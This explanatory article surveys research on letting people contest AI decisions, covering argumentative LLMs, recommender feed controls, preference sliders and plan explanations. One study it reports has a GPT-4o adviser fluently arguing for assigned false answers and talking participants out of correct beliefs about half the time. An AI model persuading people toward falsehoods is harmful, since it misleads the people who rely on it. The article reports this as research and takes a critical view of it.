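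This is the wrong order for contesting a decision, because someone who starts with the answer she wants can always find weights to justify it, if that answer is possible at all. The sensitivities are more useful on their own, because they show which argument to check first. In a graph of 72 arguments, an interface could highlight the three or four that matter most and let the user decide whether they are true.

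### Correcting the argument for everyone

A correction in ArgLLM-App changes only one conclusion, so the system could make the same mistake about the next person who books a hostel for a friend. *Argumentation for Explainable and Globally Contestable Decision Support with LLMs* (Dejl, Williams and Toni, 2026) presents ArgEval, which allows global contestation. ArgEval prepares a general graph of arguments for each possible decision in advance, and attaches to each argument a condition that states when it applies. For a particular case, a language model extracts the relevant facts, the software removes the arguments whose conditions the facts don't meet, and DF-QuAD scores the rest. Anyone who corrects an argument in the general graph changes the result for every later case to which it applies.

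The researchers tried ArgEval on treatments for glioblastoma, an aggressive brain tumour. They built graphs for nine treatments from four sets of clinical guidelines, then made up 360 patients who differed in age, general fitness, tumour location and other characteristics. An oncologist helped write the rules that determined the right answers. ArgEval matched those answers between 44% and 88% of the time, depending on its settings. The two language models it used scored 86% and 88% when given the same guidelines and asked directly. The marking was lenient, since a treatment with a score of 0.49 counted as correct whether the right answer was "not recommended" or "maybe recommended".

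Then they contested a single case, in which a version of ArgEval with an 80% match rate had ranked surgery and a stronger course of radiotherapy too highly for an elderly patient with a tumour in the thalamus, deep in the brain. They slightly adjusted the scores of the arguments about radiotherapy and clarified two descriptions so that the model would detect when a tumour's location ruled out surgery. The match rate across all 360 patients rose to 88%.

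This is good evidence that one correction can spread, but the people who made the correction had built the system, had access to an oncologist and knew the right answers. They also chose a version with room for improvement and corrected only one case. They leave user studies to future work.

A lay person's correction could just as easily make things worse for others. The traveller knows that her hostel search misled the assistant about her, but not how often such searches are a good guide to other people. If she lowered that argument's score for everyone, the assistant might start to recommend expensive flights to people who cannot afford them. Her correction should apply to her at once but count as only one piece of evidence about the general graph.

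### When the system argues back

ArgLLM-App accepts any change a user makes. In the traveller's visa example, an assistant should sometimes resist, and ordinary chatbots don't do this well. In *Toward Reasonable Parrots*, Musi, Kokciyan and colleagues (2025) cite research in which language models struggled to accept a valid counterargument without also changing their basic position. They also tested ChatGPT's response to a child asking how to persuade their parents to buy a new smartphone. It offered persuasion tips without asking the child's age or reason for wanting the phone.

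Musi and colleagues propose chatbots that question users to improve their thinking rather than to win the argument. In their prototype, a language model plays four parrots. One asks about the user's starting assumptions, another rebuts the user's arguments, a third offers alternatives and the last points out fallacies. When a child argues for a new phone by saying that all their friends have one, the parrots reply that this may not convince a parent and ask what the old phone can't do. Musi and colleagues offer only sample conversations with three models as evidence, and did not test whether anyone reasoned better afterwards.

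A parrot that rebuts whatever the traveller says would suit her if she were unsure what she wanted, but it would be tiresome if she were simply right. If she said "The hostel was for a friend", she would have to defend a plain fact. An assistant should argue back only when it has a reason, such as a visa rule that contradicts what she said.

Even when the assistant gives a reason, it may be wrong and could talk her out of the truth. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, measured how often this happens. They recruited 68 people in the United States, half with mainstream views about COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones. Participants judged whether factual claims about the disease were true, discussed them with AI over three rounds, and then judged them again. In 448 sessions, a single AI adviser, GPT-4o, argued for an answer that the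 researchers had assigned at random, so it was wrong about half the time. In another 448, two copies of GPT-4o argued for opposite answers.

| Who argued | Began right and stayed right | Began wrong and became right |
|---|---|---|
| One adviser, for the true answer | 90% | 75% |
| One adviser, for the false answer | 49% | 19% |
| Two debaters, one on each side | 80–88% | 33–62% |

(The ranges for debate depend on how confident people were at the start.)

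The second row covers the 140 sessions in which a person held a true belief and a machine argued fluently against it. In half of them, the person gave up the right answer. People with mainstream views did so 60% of the time, perhaps because they were less used to doubting an authoritative source. Far fewer people abandoned a correct answer with a debate. Overall accuracy rose from 63% to 70% with a debate and fell from 61% to 60% with a single adviser.

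Debate also helped people judge how confident to be. Their Brier score, the average squared gap between their confidence and whether they were right, was 0.231 after debates and 0.335 after a single adviser, where lower is better. A person who always reported 50% confidence would score 0.25, which is better than people did with a single adviser.

One drawback of debate is that it changed the minds of people who began wrong less often than a single adviser arguing for the truth did. Persuasion can do good, as in an experiment Musi and colleagues mention, where conversations with GPT-4 led people to give up conspiracy theories. But a lay person usually can't tell in advance whether the machine arguing with her is right, and if she can't, she is safer hearing both sides. Debate may also help some people more than others. It beat the single adviser by 15 percentage points among people with mainstream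 views but by only 5 among sceptics, a difference that could be due to chance.

These results apply better to some of the traveller's claims than to others. The participants judged published science, about which they had no private knowledge, and they had no personal stake in the answer. The traveller would be much harder to talk out of her own reason for looking at hostels. She is in much the same position as the participants when the question is whether she needs a transit visa. If she correctly says that she does and the assistant confidently argues that she doesn't, she may well give in and not discover the mistake until she reaches the airport. GPT-4o is also an old model, and a newer one might argue more skilfully for a false answer.

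An assistant that disputes what she says should therefore also present the best case that she is right and cite the sources for it. Argumentative LLMs already write an argument for each side, but the same model then scores both. A company would do better to use a different model, or the visa rules, to decide how much each argument counts. Three rounds of debate took participants about 11 minutes per claim. Few people would spend that long on a stopover, though someone facing a large fine might.

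## Inspecting and changing inferred preferences

Even if the traveller corrects the assistant's belief about her savings, it still has to estimate how much a faster flight is worth to her. She may never have put a number on this, so systems usually infer it from choices. When someone books one of several routes, or watches one video and skips the next, a system can learn from the choice as a pairwise comparison.

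### From choices to a weight

Suppose the assistant scores every route from 0 to 1 for cheapness and for speed. A €60 fare scores 1 for cheapness and a €260 fare scores 0. Cheapness has a weight *w* between 0 and 1, and speed has the remaining weight. The weighted total is the route's utility:

*U* = *w* × cheapness + (1 − *w*) × speed

The two-stop route costs €80 and scores 0.9 for cheapness and 0.2 for speed. The one-stop route costs €140 and scores 0.6 for both. The direct flight costs €220 and scores 0.2 for cheapness and 1.0 for speed.

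| Weight on cheapness | Two-stop | One-stop | Direct | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0.48 | 0.60 | 0.68 | Direct |
| 0.55 | 0.585 | 0.60 | 0.56 | One-stop |
| 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.60 | 0.44 | Two-stop |

The direct flight ranks first when *w* is below 0.5, the one-stop route when *w* is between 0.5 and about 0.57, and the two-stop route when *w* is higher.

The assistant can't observe *w*, so it has to work backwards from her bookings. People are also inconsistent, and she might choose the direct flight one month and the two-stop route the next. The Bradley–Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952, allows for this. Applied to utilities, it gives the probability that a person chooses option A over option B:

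*P*(A over B) = e^(*βU*_A) / (e^(*βU*_A) + e^(*βU*_B))

Here *β* measures how closely her choices follow her utilities. If *β* is 0, she chooses at random, and if it is very large, she almost always takes the option with the higher utility. With *w* = 0.6 and *β* = 10, the two-stop route has a utility of 0.62 and the direct flight 0.52, so she would choose the two-stop route 73% of the time. The assistant learns her preference by finding the values of *w* and *β* that make her actual bookings most probable.

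### Different weights can fit the same choices

Suppose she has always taken the two-stop route when all three were available. If she always picks the best route, every weight from 0.58 to 1 fits that record equally well. But these weights can predict different choices when a new option appears, such as a €60 coach that takes two days and scores 1 for cheapness and 0 for speed. At a weight of 0.6, the two-stop route beats the coach by 0.62 to 0.60, but at 0.9 the coach wins by 0.90 to 0.83. The assistant could settle this by asking whether she would take the coach to save another €20. If she says no, her weight must be below 0.67.

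Inconsistent choices create a different ambiguity. If she picks the two-stop route over the direct flight 73% of the time, she may have a weight of 0.6 and follow it closely (*β* = 10), or a weight of 0.8 and follow it loosely (*β* = 2.5). Her choices between the two-stop and one-stop routes would also be similar in both cases, with the two-stop route chosen 55% of the time in the first and 60% in the second. The assistant would need several hundred bookings to tell the two cases apart, more than most people make for one destination.

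The hardest case is when the assistant's model leaves out a feature that matters to the user. Perhaps both faster routes leave at six in the morning, which she hates. If her true weight on cheapness is 0.4 and an early start lowers a route's score by 0.25, the two-stop route scores 0.48, the direct flight 0.43 and the one-stop route 0.35. She books the two-stop route, and an assistant that ignores departure times infers that she cares mostly about price. More bookings of the same kind would make it more confident in that inference. She can correct the error in a sentence, but only if the interface gives her a place to enter it.

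### What a slider shows and hides

The simplest way to let a user inspect the estimate is to show the weight on a slider. If the slider puts the weight on price at 0.7, she can see that the assistant has estimated that price matters more to her than time. She can then move the slider and see how the ranking of routes changes, without needing to know what a utility is.

An unmarked slider can still be confusing. She could drag it from 1 down to 0.6 and see no change, because the two-stop route ranks first throughout that range. Moving it slightly further, from 0.58 to 0.49, changes the top route twice. The assistant could mark the points on the slider where the top route changes.

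Marks wouldn't help with the early start. She knows 0.7 is wrong and drags the slider to 0.4, her true weight. The assistant then books the direct flight at six in the morning. Her correction was accurate, but the result is worse than before. No position on this slider expresses "I care about speed, but not that early", so she would have to add a feature.

The slider also doesn't show the scale behind each score. Suppose a €460 business-class fare appears, and the assistant stretches its cheapness scale to run from €60 to €460. The three original routes now score 0.95, 0.8 and 0.6 for cheapness. At a weight of 0.6, the direct flight now ranks first instead of the two-stop route, although neither her preferences nor these routes' fares have changed. A weight of 0.6 therefore means little to her unless the assistant translates it into something like "you would pay up to €50 to arrive three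 hours earlier".

### Letting users name the features

An interface that first asks people what they care about would avoid some of these problems. Turan, Collins and colleagues described one in a 2023 roadmap for the Open Agency Architecture, a proposal for making advanced AI safe by separating the tasks of modelling the world, collecting people's preferences, and planning. They intended early versions to help institutions make decisions such as how to divide a budget.

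The interface would work in this order:

1. It asks participants which features of the decision they care about.
2. It proposes a way to measure each feature. For fairness, the roadmap suggests the Gini coefficient, a standard measure of inequality.
3. It generates a varied set of possible decisions, including the best one for each feature.
4. It gives each of the *n* features a weight of 1/*n* and places the decisions on a line from worst to best.
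5. Participants raise or lower the weights, which always add up to 1, and see the decisions move along the line.

The roadmap presents this as something to build. The closest working software it mentions is a "very alpha" tool from another group, QURI, for ranking and comparing how much people value different things.

Some of its details would influence the traveller before she changed anything. If she names cheapness and speed, each starts with a weight of 0.5. The one-stop route and the direct flight then tie at 0.60, and the two-stop route scores 0.55. The line stretches to fit the lowest and highest scores, so the two-stop route would appear at the "worst" end, as far as possible from the other two, even though it scores only 0.05 less. If she also names "few stops", each feature starts with a weight of a third. Routes with few stops tend to be fast, so the two features that favour fast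 routes together have twice the weight of cheapness, which she may not have intended.

People are most likely to need to contest something in the second step. The Gini coefficient is the average gap between two people's shares, divided by twice the average share. It is 0 when everyone gets the same amount and approaches 1 when one person gets everything. Suppose a city divides €60,000 among three neighbourhoods in shares of €10,000, €20,000 and €30,000. The Gini coefficient is 0.22 whether the largest share goes to the poorest neighbourhood or the richest, because the formula doesn't depend on who gets which share. An equal split ranks as better than either division because its coefficient is 0.

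A resident who thinks fairness means helping the poorest neighbourhood most would therefore get the opposite of what she wants by raising the weight on fairness. She disagrees with how the system measures fairness, but she may not realise this if the screen only has a slider labelled "fairness". Showing her the two unequal budgets and saying that the system rates them equally fair would help, because she can disagree with that without knowing the formula. The traveller could likewise discover that "speed" means time in the air, when she cares about hours of missed work.

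With several participants, someone would still have to combine their weights into one decision, which is a separate problem.

### Editing a description of one's tastes

A film service may need to track hundreds of features, too many for users to adjust with individual sliders. *On Natural Language User Profiles for Transparent and Scrutable Recommendation* (2022) proposed replacing the sliders with a written description of the user's interests, short and clear enough for her to review and edit. The system would write the description from her ratings or past choices and base its recommendations only on that text. If it also used her history directly, an edit might have little effect. *Large Language Model Driven Recommendation* (2024), a review of the field, suggests that users might edit such a profile to correct errors, protect their privacy and control how a system represents them.

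*Transparent and Scrutable Recommendations Using Natural Language User Profiles* (2024) presents a working method that writes a profile from a person's reviews and ratings, partly in their own vocabulary. It argues that prose is closer to how people describe their preferences than a list of tags is. A tag such as "crime" can't express that someone likes detective stories but not ones about missing children.

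Even when a profile is readable, editing it may barely change the recommendations. *Reproducing Transparent and Scrutable Recommendations* tested this method in September 2026 with a profile that said the user liked romantic comedies. The researchers changed it to say that her favourite genre was crime and mystery thrillers, then compared the predicted ratings of 330 romance, action and crime films. The predicted ratings rose by an average of 0.07 points out of 5, with about the same increase in all three genres. Crime films' share of the top 50 rose from 28% to 30%.

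The system had mostly learned to predict ratings by adding two numbers:

predicted rating ≈ how generously this user rates + how well people rate this film

Editing the profile changes the first number, which is the same for every film, so the films' order barely changes. The researchers also altered the network's internal activations directly, as the chatbot dashboards that steer a model do. This raised a probe's estimate of the probability that the user preferred crime films from 6% to 100%, but moved those films by at most 0.2 places out of 330.

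The researchers blame the system's training, rather than the profile, for the edits' ineffectiveness. The system had learned from ratings of films that people had chosen to watch, so its training data never paired anyone with a film they would have avoided. When tested on ranking one film a user had chosen against 99 the user hadn't, it did no better than chance, while an older method trained to rank films did much better. Also training the profile system to rank films might make edits effective, but the researchers did not try it.

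In *SteerEval*, Zhou, Turnbull and colleagues (2026) had more success with language models that score each film against the profile. They simulated edits on 94 topics, including 19 genres and 75 content warnings, such as a warning that a dog dies. A typical edit added one sentence saying that the user did or didn't want such films. The average shift was in the right direction for 89 topics when the edit was meant to increase recommendations of such films, and for 76 when it was meant to reduce them.

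The shifts were small. Zhou and colleagues measured the chance that a film with the content would rank above one without it. Asking for less of the content lowered that chance by 2.7 percentage points on average, and by only 0.1 points for films in which the dog dies. The model often lacked information about which films these were. When the researchers added that information to the film descriptions, requests to avoid the content warnings worked about ten times as well, lowering the chance by 17 points. The model, Llama-3.1-8B, was also small and old, and a newer one would probably have more information about films.

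With a ranking method that needs less computation, asking to avoid a topic raised the chance that the topic ranked higher by 4.7 points. The method converts the profile and each film's description into lists of numbers and recommends the films whose numbers are most similar to the profile's. If a user writes that she doesn't want horror films, her profile now mentions horror, which makes it more similar to horror films. She could not guess this from reading her profile, which would describe her wishes accurately.

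### Do the controls on real feeds work?

Instagram's "Your Algorithm" page shows users an AI-generated summary of the topics that influence what they see, and lets them ask for more or less of a topic or add a new one. According to Instagram's *Introducing a new way to see and control your algorithm* (2025), the page launched in the United States on 10 December 2025 for Reels, the app's short videos. By 10 June 2026, it also covered the main feed and the Explore page, and was available worldwide in English. Users can also change their preferences by tapping labels such as "From Running" on some recommended posts.

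These labels are useful because they connect an inference about her to its effect while she is looking at that effect. They don't show why Instagram inferred that she likes running. If the reason is that she watched three videos about a friend's marathon, she has to work that out herself. Instagram gives no figures for how much an edit changes the feed, but tests of older controls on other platforms give some idea of what to expect.

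Two studies of YouTube's feedback buttons seem to contradict each other. *Does This Button Work?* (Ricks and McCrosky, 2022), a Mozilla Foundation study, used recommendation data shared by 22,722 volunteers. A browser extension gave them a button to stop unwanted recommendations. When they clicked it, the extension pressed one of YouTube's own buttons in the background. Engadget reported that "Don't recommend channel" prevented 43% of unwanted recommendations, while "Not interested" prevented only about 11%. But *How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos* (Liu, Wu and Resnick, 2023) found that "Not interested" removed 88% of unwanted recommendations from the homepage.

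Much of the difference arises because Liu and colleagues used simulated users. In August 2022, each one watched 40 videos on a political or religious topic, then repeatedly clicked "Not interested" on any homepage recommendation from that topic's channels. Mozilla's volunteers clicked on whatever annoyed them and may have gone on watching similar videos. The 88% is therefore what the button can do for someone who is very persistent and watches nothing else on the topic, and most people would probably experience something closer to the 11%. Even the simulated users had little effect on the recommendations beside a video that was playing.

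Liu and colleagues also surveyed 300 adult YouTube users in the United States, and 44% didn't know that the "Not interested" button existed.

On TikTok, the button with the same name is in the Share menu, or appears after a long press on the video. Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *When 'For You' Isn't For You*, tested it with automated accounts. They trained an account to like cooking videos and made copies with the same viewing history, so that any later difference between their feeds would come from what the copies did next. Over the next 200 videos, cooking made up 30.5% of the feed for copies that kept watching it, 16% for those that skipped it and 4.75% for those that marked it "Not interested". The last figure was not significantly different from the share of cooking videos shown to an account that had never shown an interest in them.

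Kaplan and colleagues then ran 15 larger trials on cooking, fitness and sports betting. The button worked better than skipping in 10 of them, and the other five showed no clear difference. After 200 videos, some accounts stopped objecting and started to watch the topic again. The researchers counted a relapse if such an account then received significantly more of the topic than one that kept objecting.

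| Topic | Relapses after skipping | Relapses after "Not interested" |
|---|---|---|
| Cooking | 5 of 5 trials | 2 of 5 trials |
| Fitness | 4 of 5 trials | 2 of 5 trials |
| Sports betting | 2 of 5 trials | 1 of 5 trials |

The effect of stating disinterest lasted longer than the effect of habitually skipping, but it didn't always persist after behaviour changed. Five trials per topic are too few to tell whether the results for betting and cooking really differ.

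The evidence for advertising controls is weaker. In *Why am I Still Seeing This*, Castleman and Korolova (2024) collected 3,868 ads that 201 Facebook users saw in early 2024. A random group of users told Facebook to show fewer ads about parenting or about body weight. Among people assigned to parenting, the share of ads on that topic fell from 16% to 14% for those who used the control and rose from 13% to 19% for those who didn't. Among people assigned to body weight, the share rose from 4% to 11% with the control and from 3% to 16% without it.

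Neither difference was statistically significant, but Castleman and Korolova go a little too far in calling the control ineffective. Both differences favoured the control, and each person shared at most 22 ads, so the study could easily have missed a modest effect. The researchers had also sent many participants to the websites of related advertisers, which would raise the ad counts. The study does show that the control fell well short of stopping the ads, so a parent who has lost a child and asks for fewer baby ads would still see some.

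The control stops advertisers from targeting a person by her listed interests, but Castleman and Korolova suspect that Facebook no longer relies on these, since Meta's AI increasingly picks the audience from people's behaviour. They couldn't observe this directly. Facebook's explanations of why a user saw an ad were little help, because 67% of those for local businesses' ads mentioned only general facts such as her age, language or country.

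Outside auditors don't always check for such failures. The EU's Digital Services Act requires large platforms to let users change or opt out of personalised recommendations, and to have auditors check that they comply. *Beyond the Checkbox* (2026) compared what the auditors did. YouTube's auditors said they had inspected recommendations before and after changing the settings. Facebook's auditors reported that users could easily find and change the option, but that doesn't show whether the feed changes when they do.

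Some people avoid feeds based on inferred preferences altogether. On the social network Bluesky, tools such as Skyfeed and Graze let users build a feed from rules about topics, keywords and authors. *Social Media Feed Elicitation* (2026) reports that tens of thousands of these feeds are available for anyone to adopt, and some have tens of thousands of users. People who don't want to write rules can pick a feed someone else has built, and switch if they don't like it.

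### When people say one thing and do another

A user might mark betting videos "Not interested" in March, then watch six of them one night in April. What she told the platform (her stated preference) would then conflict with what her behaviour implies (her revealed preference). Making the button more reliable wouldn't settle which preference the platform should follow.

There are good reasons to follow what people do rather than what they say. The traveller may sincerely say that she would pay for a direct flight but book the €80 route whenever she sees the prices. People also describe the tastes they would like to have, and they can't put most of their finer preferences into words. If one of the TikTok accounts had belonged to someone who had taken up cooking again, a feed that kept hiding recipes would have been a failure.

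But behaviour only shows what someone chose from the options she had, in the state she was in. The traveller might book the cheap route because she can't afford another. People watch things that upset them. A feed full of betting videos also creates more chances to watch one, and the experiments on Newcomb's paradox suggest that a prediction can make some people more likely to do what it describes. Viewing history would also not show several reasons Zhou and colleagues mention for editing a profile, such as a painful subject, a long-term goal or a child in the room.

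Much of the disagreement is about what a recommender is for. Developers usually judge one by whether it predicts what a person will choose next. Edits look like noise by that standard, which is why Zhou and colleagues expected them to reduce accuracy. But someone trying to stop gambling wants a prediction that they will gamble to be wrong.

Averaging the inferred and stated weights doesn't solve the problem. If the traveller's bookings imply a weight of 0.7 on cheapness and she says it should be 0.4, the assistant would use 0.55 and choose the one-stop route, which she has neither asked for nor ever booked.

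When a user asks not to see something, the request should probably stand until she withdraws it, whatever she watches in the meantime, because wrongly hiding videos is likely to do much less harm than wrongly showing them. Someone who stops seeing recipes loses little and can easily bring them back, but a run of betting videos could seriously harm someone with a gambling problem. A user's behaviour is a better guide to which of the remaining videos she would enjoy.

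The traveller's case is less serious, and the assistant can ask her: "You said speed matters more, but you've booked the cheaper route four times. Was it the price?" She might say that it was and that she had been fooling herself, or that the faster flights all left at six in the morning.

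## Questioning and revising a plan

Even if the assistant has an exact model of how the traveller weighs speed against price, it may choose a route she objects to. The simplest way for her to begin is to ask a contrastive question of the form "why this plan and not that one?" Because she names an alternative she understands, the answer can cover only the differences between that alternative and the assistant's plan.

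When a user asks why a plan doesn't include her alternative, the planner adds that alternative as a requirement and plans again. If she asks why she isn't flying direct on Friday, the planner finds a plan that costs €220 instead of €80, and the assistant can tell her that the direct flight costs €140 more. If no plan meets the requirement, the assistant names the constraint that rules it out, for instance that the flight is full. She can respond to a higher price by saying that she would pay it, while a constraint is a factual claim that she can check with the airline. An assistant built on a language model may not have found the best plan at first, so working out her alternative sometimes shows that she was right.

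### Whose model of the task should change

Planning software works from a task model *M*, which contains the starting facts, the goal and the available actions. Each action has a cost, preconditions and effects. The cost of a plan *π*, written *C(π, M)*, is the sum of the costs of its actions, or infinity if any action's preconditions don't hold. *C\*(M)* is the lowest cost of any plan that reaches the goal.

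A person may have a different model from the planner's, and may therefore expect a different plan. Chakraborti and colleagues formalised this in 2017 as model reconciliation, and Valmeekam, Sreedharan and colleagues (2022), in *RADAR-X*, build on their definition. Let *M_R* be the planner's model, *M_H* the person's model and *π\** the planner's best plan. An explanation is the smallest set of corrections *E* to the person's model, taken from the differences between the two models, that gives:

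*C(π\*, M_H + E)* = *C\*(M_H + E)*

Once she accepts these corrections, the planner's plan is also the best one in her own model.

The traveller has to be home in Leeds by Monday morning. The assistant converts her time into euros so that every plan has a single cost. She believes direct flights leave every day. The assistant correctly rules out direct flights on Sundays, but it wrongly treats Sunday as the earliest day she can leave Lisbon.

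| Plan | Cost in the assistant's model | Cost in her model |
|---|---|---|
| Sunday, two stops | 230 | 230 |
| Sunday, direct | impossible (no such flight) | 190 |
| Saturday, direct | impossible (she has to stay) | 200 |

The assistant proposes a Sunday flight with two stops. Learning only that there are no direct flights on Sundays wouldn't make the user agree, because she would then want to fly on Saturday. The smallest explanation that satisfies the definition therefore also has to include the claim that she can't leave on Saturday. That claim is about her own schedule, and it is false.

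Model reconciliation only ever corrects the person. Contesting a plan often needs a correction *E′* to the planner's model, under which the person's plan *π′* is better:

*C(π′, M_R + E′)* < *C(π\*, M_R + E′)*

If *E′* is "she can leave on Saturday", the left side is 200 and the right side is 230, so the assistant should book the Saturday flight. In a good conversation, she would learn about Sundays, because the airline's timetable is better evidence than her memory, and the assistant would learn about Saturday, because she knows her own plans.

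RADAR-X, the planning interface that Valmeekam and colleagues built, could not handle a disagreement about when the traveller is free. It assumes that the system and the user agree on the starting facts and the goal, and can differ only about what the actions cost, require or do. It also assumes that the system already has the user's model. These assumptions may be realistic for the trained experts it was designed for.

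RADAR-X improves on the original method by answering contrastive questions. It looks for the smallest set of corrections that would refute the alternative the user named, and ignores other plans she might prefer. If the traveller asks why she can't fly direct on Sunday, the correction about Sunday flights is enough. This answer is half as long as the full explanation, but it omits the claim that she can't leave on Saturday, which she would have disputed at once. Contrastive answers are easier to take in, but they expose only the mistakes that a person thinks to ask about. The assistant could address this by also listing whatever it had assumed about the user.

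### When a question reveals a preference

A user who asks "why not fly direct?" probably wants to fly direct, so RADAR-X treats the suggested alternative as evidence of an unstated preference and revises the plan to fit it. In the demonstration, a fire chief in Tempe, Arizona, asks for a plan that sends out both small and big fire engines and issues both a social media post and a press statement. Neither pair is possible in the system's model. The two kinds of engine can't go out together, and the post rules out a separate statement because reporters would pick up the news from it.

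The interface offers three ways to revise the plan:

- **Closest plan.** The planner keeps as much of the request as it can, because dropping any requested action adds a large cost. Here it keeps the small engines and the press statement.
- **Conflict sets.** The system shows the chief each group of actions that clash and asks her to give one up.
- **Plausible sets.** The system lists the largest combinations that would work, and she picks one.

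The closest plan takes the least effort, but it may keep the wrong part of a request. If the traveller asks to fly direct on Sunday, the planner could keep Sunday and drop the direct flight, even though she cared about the direct flight. Asking "Which matters more, flying direct or leaving on Sunday?" would settle this with one answer. It would also protect her if the system had misread a question she asked out of curiosity. However, finding the conflicts can be slow, because the number of possible combinations doubles with each action in the request. It took about 30 seconds for the chief's four actions.

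Valmeekam and colleagues timed and demonstrated these revisions but tested only the explanations on people. They asked 35 students to choose a plan for a simple logistics problem. The system then suggested a plan that seemed impossible from what the students knew, because the researchers had withheld two facts. Of the 32 who asked for an explanation, 12 asked why the system hadn't suggested their own plan and 20 asked why it had chosen its plan over all others. Students who asked the first question got one missing fact and could then ask for the other, while those who asked the second got both at once. In the end, 83% of those who received the facts one at a time accepted the plan, compared with 42% of those who received them together.

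Smaller pieces may well be easier to absorb, but the two groups could also have differed from the start, because the students chose their own question. Acceptance is also a poor measure of whether an explanation helps people contest a plan. The system was right every time, so a student who accepted everything would have looked like a success. The study can't show whether either kind of explanation would have helped someone reject a bad plan.

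### Beliefs, desires and valuings

The reasons of a belief-desire-intention (BDI) agent are easy to state because it chooses actions using a tree of goals, with different ways to achieve each goal and conditions for using each way. Winikoff (2026), in *Contrastive Explanations of BDI Agents*, uses this tree to explain the agent's choices in the terms people use for their own: desires (what the agent was trying to achieve), beliefs (which conditions held) and valuings (which available option it preferred).

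In Winikoff's example, an agent wants coffee. It can use a staff card to get free but poor coffee from a kitchen, visit a colleague who has better coffee, or pay at a shop. It takes its own staff card and goes to the kitchen. A full answer to "why did you get your own card?" has six parts, including that the colleague was out and that the agent preferred kitchen coffee to shop coffee. A contrastive explanation, which answers "why your own card instead of someone else's?", has only two parts: the agent had its own card, and it preferred to use it. Winikoff's method produces this shorter answer by removing any reason that applies equally to both options. In tests on 1,000 random trees, the typical contrastive explanation stayed about the same length as full explanations grew beyond ten parts.

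This format would suit the traveller, because each part of the answer needs a different correction. "You have to stay until Sunday" is a belief she can deny. "I preferred a cheaper route to a faster one" is a valuing she can say she doesn't share. The desire might also be wrong, for instance if the assistant is trying to get her to Leeds on Sunday night when Monday morning would do.

Winikoff tested the explanations in an online survey and analysed 104 of the 161 responses after removing careless or inconsistent ones. People read about a pancake-making robot and a search-and-rescue drone, in three situations each, and received a full explanation, a contrastive one or none. Contrastive explanations led to more trust than full ones, with medians of 3.5 against 3.0 out of 5 for the robot and 3.67 against 3.17 for the drone. But people preferred the contrastive version in only two situations.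 They preferred the full version in two others and had no clear preference in the rest.

One of the failures shows why the user should choose the alternative that the robot's action is compared with. The robot explained why it had flipped a pancake with a spatula instead of tossing it, but left out that the pancake was ready to flip. The explanation didn't help anyone who wanted to know why the robot had flipped it at that moment.

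Neither kind of explanation raised trust significantly above the level among people who received none, and in two of the six situations, people who read a full explanation were less likely to believe that the system had acted correctly. Winikoff suspects that long or complicated explanations put people off. Lower confidence isn't necessarily bad when the goal is to let people contest a plan, since a person who sees the reasons may find one she disagrees with. But it would be a problem here if the systems acted well, as Winikoff assumes they did. Participants could only rate what they read, so the study didn't test whether they would have changed the right part of a faulty plan.

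### Editing, interrupting and approving

An agent built on a language model usually writes its plan in ordinary sentences rather than as a goal tree, and carries it out with tools such as a booking site. For the outward journey, the plan might be to search for Friday flights, choose the cheapest, enter the traveller's details and pay. She could edit the plan before the agent starts, interrupt the agent while it works, or approve or refuse individual actions.

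These controls catch different mistakes. By editing the plan, she can add "avoid routes that need a transit visa" before the agent does any work. Interrupting helps if she is watching and notices that the agent is searching from the wrong airport, but it may come too late. If the agent books each flight separately and she stops it after the first, she has a ticket to Amsterdam and no onward flight to Lisbon. The agent should therefore leave anything irreversible until the end and ask for approval then. She could still approve a bad route, because a payment screen can show the right date and price without mentioning the visa.

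In *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025), 248 people used such an agent for six simulated everyday tasks, including booking flights and making credit card payments. The researchers varied how much people took part in the planning and in the step-by-step execution. Taking part helped them repair imperfect plans and fix errors during execution, which could improve the results.

Taking part in the planning did not help people judge when to trust the results. He and colleagues suggest that the agent's plans sounded plausible enough to mislead people even when they were wrong. Taking part also demanded a lot of mental effort, left people less confident in their decisions and, in some tasks, made the plans worse. A company therefore can't assume that a plan is sound just because a customer had the chance to edit it.

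The study treats the person as a possible "sound planner" who corrects the language model's draft. The traveller can correct mistakes about her own diary but not about visa rules. A faulty plan can also read well if its fault is an omission. "Search for flights, choose the cheapest and pay" contains no false statement, but it leaves out a visa check, which she would look for only if she already knew that she might need a visa.

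### Turning a plan into questions

Programmers have the same trouble with the plans that coding agents write. *Decision-Oriented Programming with Aporia* (Kasibatla, Pierce and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a programmer adding privacy rules to a website for reviewing conference papers. The agent's plan hides reviewers' identities from authors. He approves it because it sounds sensible, without noticing that reviewers can still see who the authors are.

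Their tool, Aporia, asks about such choices before it writes any code. A typical question is "Should reviewer identities be hidden from authors?", and Aporia presents a case for each answer. The programmer answers yes or no and can add a comment, for example that authors should also be hidden from reviewers. Aporia keeps the answers in a list the programmer can edit, and turns each one into tests that check the finished code. Other tools keep the plan as a document. In Cocoa, which supports research, a person and an AI draft and carry out the plan together.

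Fourteen programmers did one 25-minute task with Aporia and another with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which ran on the same model. Afterwards they described the rules their software enforced, without looking at the code. With Claude Code, 12.1% of the rules they described contradicted what the code did, compared with 4.7% with Aporia. They also made about three times as many decisions with Aporia, mostly because it prompted them to. One programmer who had used Claude Code realised during the survey, "I was not careful enough to approve the plan."

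Questions didn't always make people think. Another participant admitted to "just kind of clicking yes" on some of them, and most participants paid little attention to the tests. Kasibatla and colleagues also point out that the agent may fail to ask about something important. If the traveller's assistant misses the need for a visa, it will neither include visas in a plan nor ask about them.

These participants all knew Python and used AI agents several times a week, so the figures can't be generalized to lay users. The approach might still suit the traveller if the questions were about her circumstances and wishes. She may not see why "book separate tickets" matters in a plan, but she can easily answer "If you missed your connection, could you afford to buy another flight?" However, the study measured whether participants knew what a plan contained, not whether they knew if it would work.

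### How many checks are enough

The traveller could test a finished plan by picking a few details and asking the assistant to back them up. In *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026) work out when passing such a test justifies accepting a claim. They borrow from computer science the idea of an interactive proof, in which a weak verifier questions a powerful prover it doesn't trust.

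In their main example, a language model draws up a conference schedule and claims that it has no conflicts. For ten sessions, the organiser can list 100 requirements. Ten are that each session takes place when its speakers and room are available. The other 90 are that each of the 45 possible pairs of sessions has no room clash and no speaker clash. The organiser draws a requirement at random, asks the model for the relevant entries and compares them with the original records. If the schedule contains a conflict, each draw has at least a 1 in 100 chance of finding one, however persuasive the model is.

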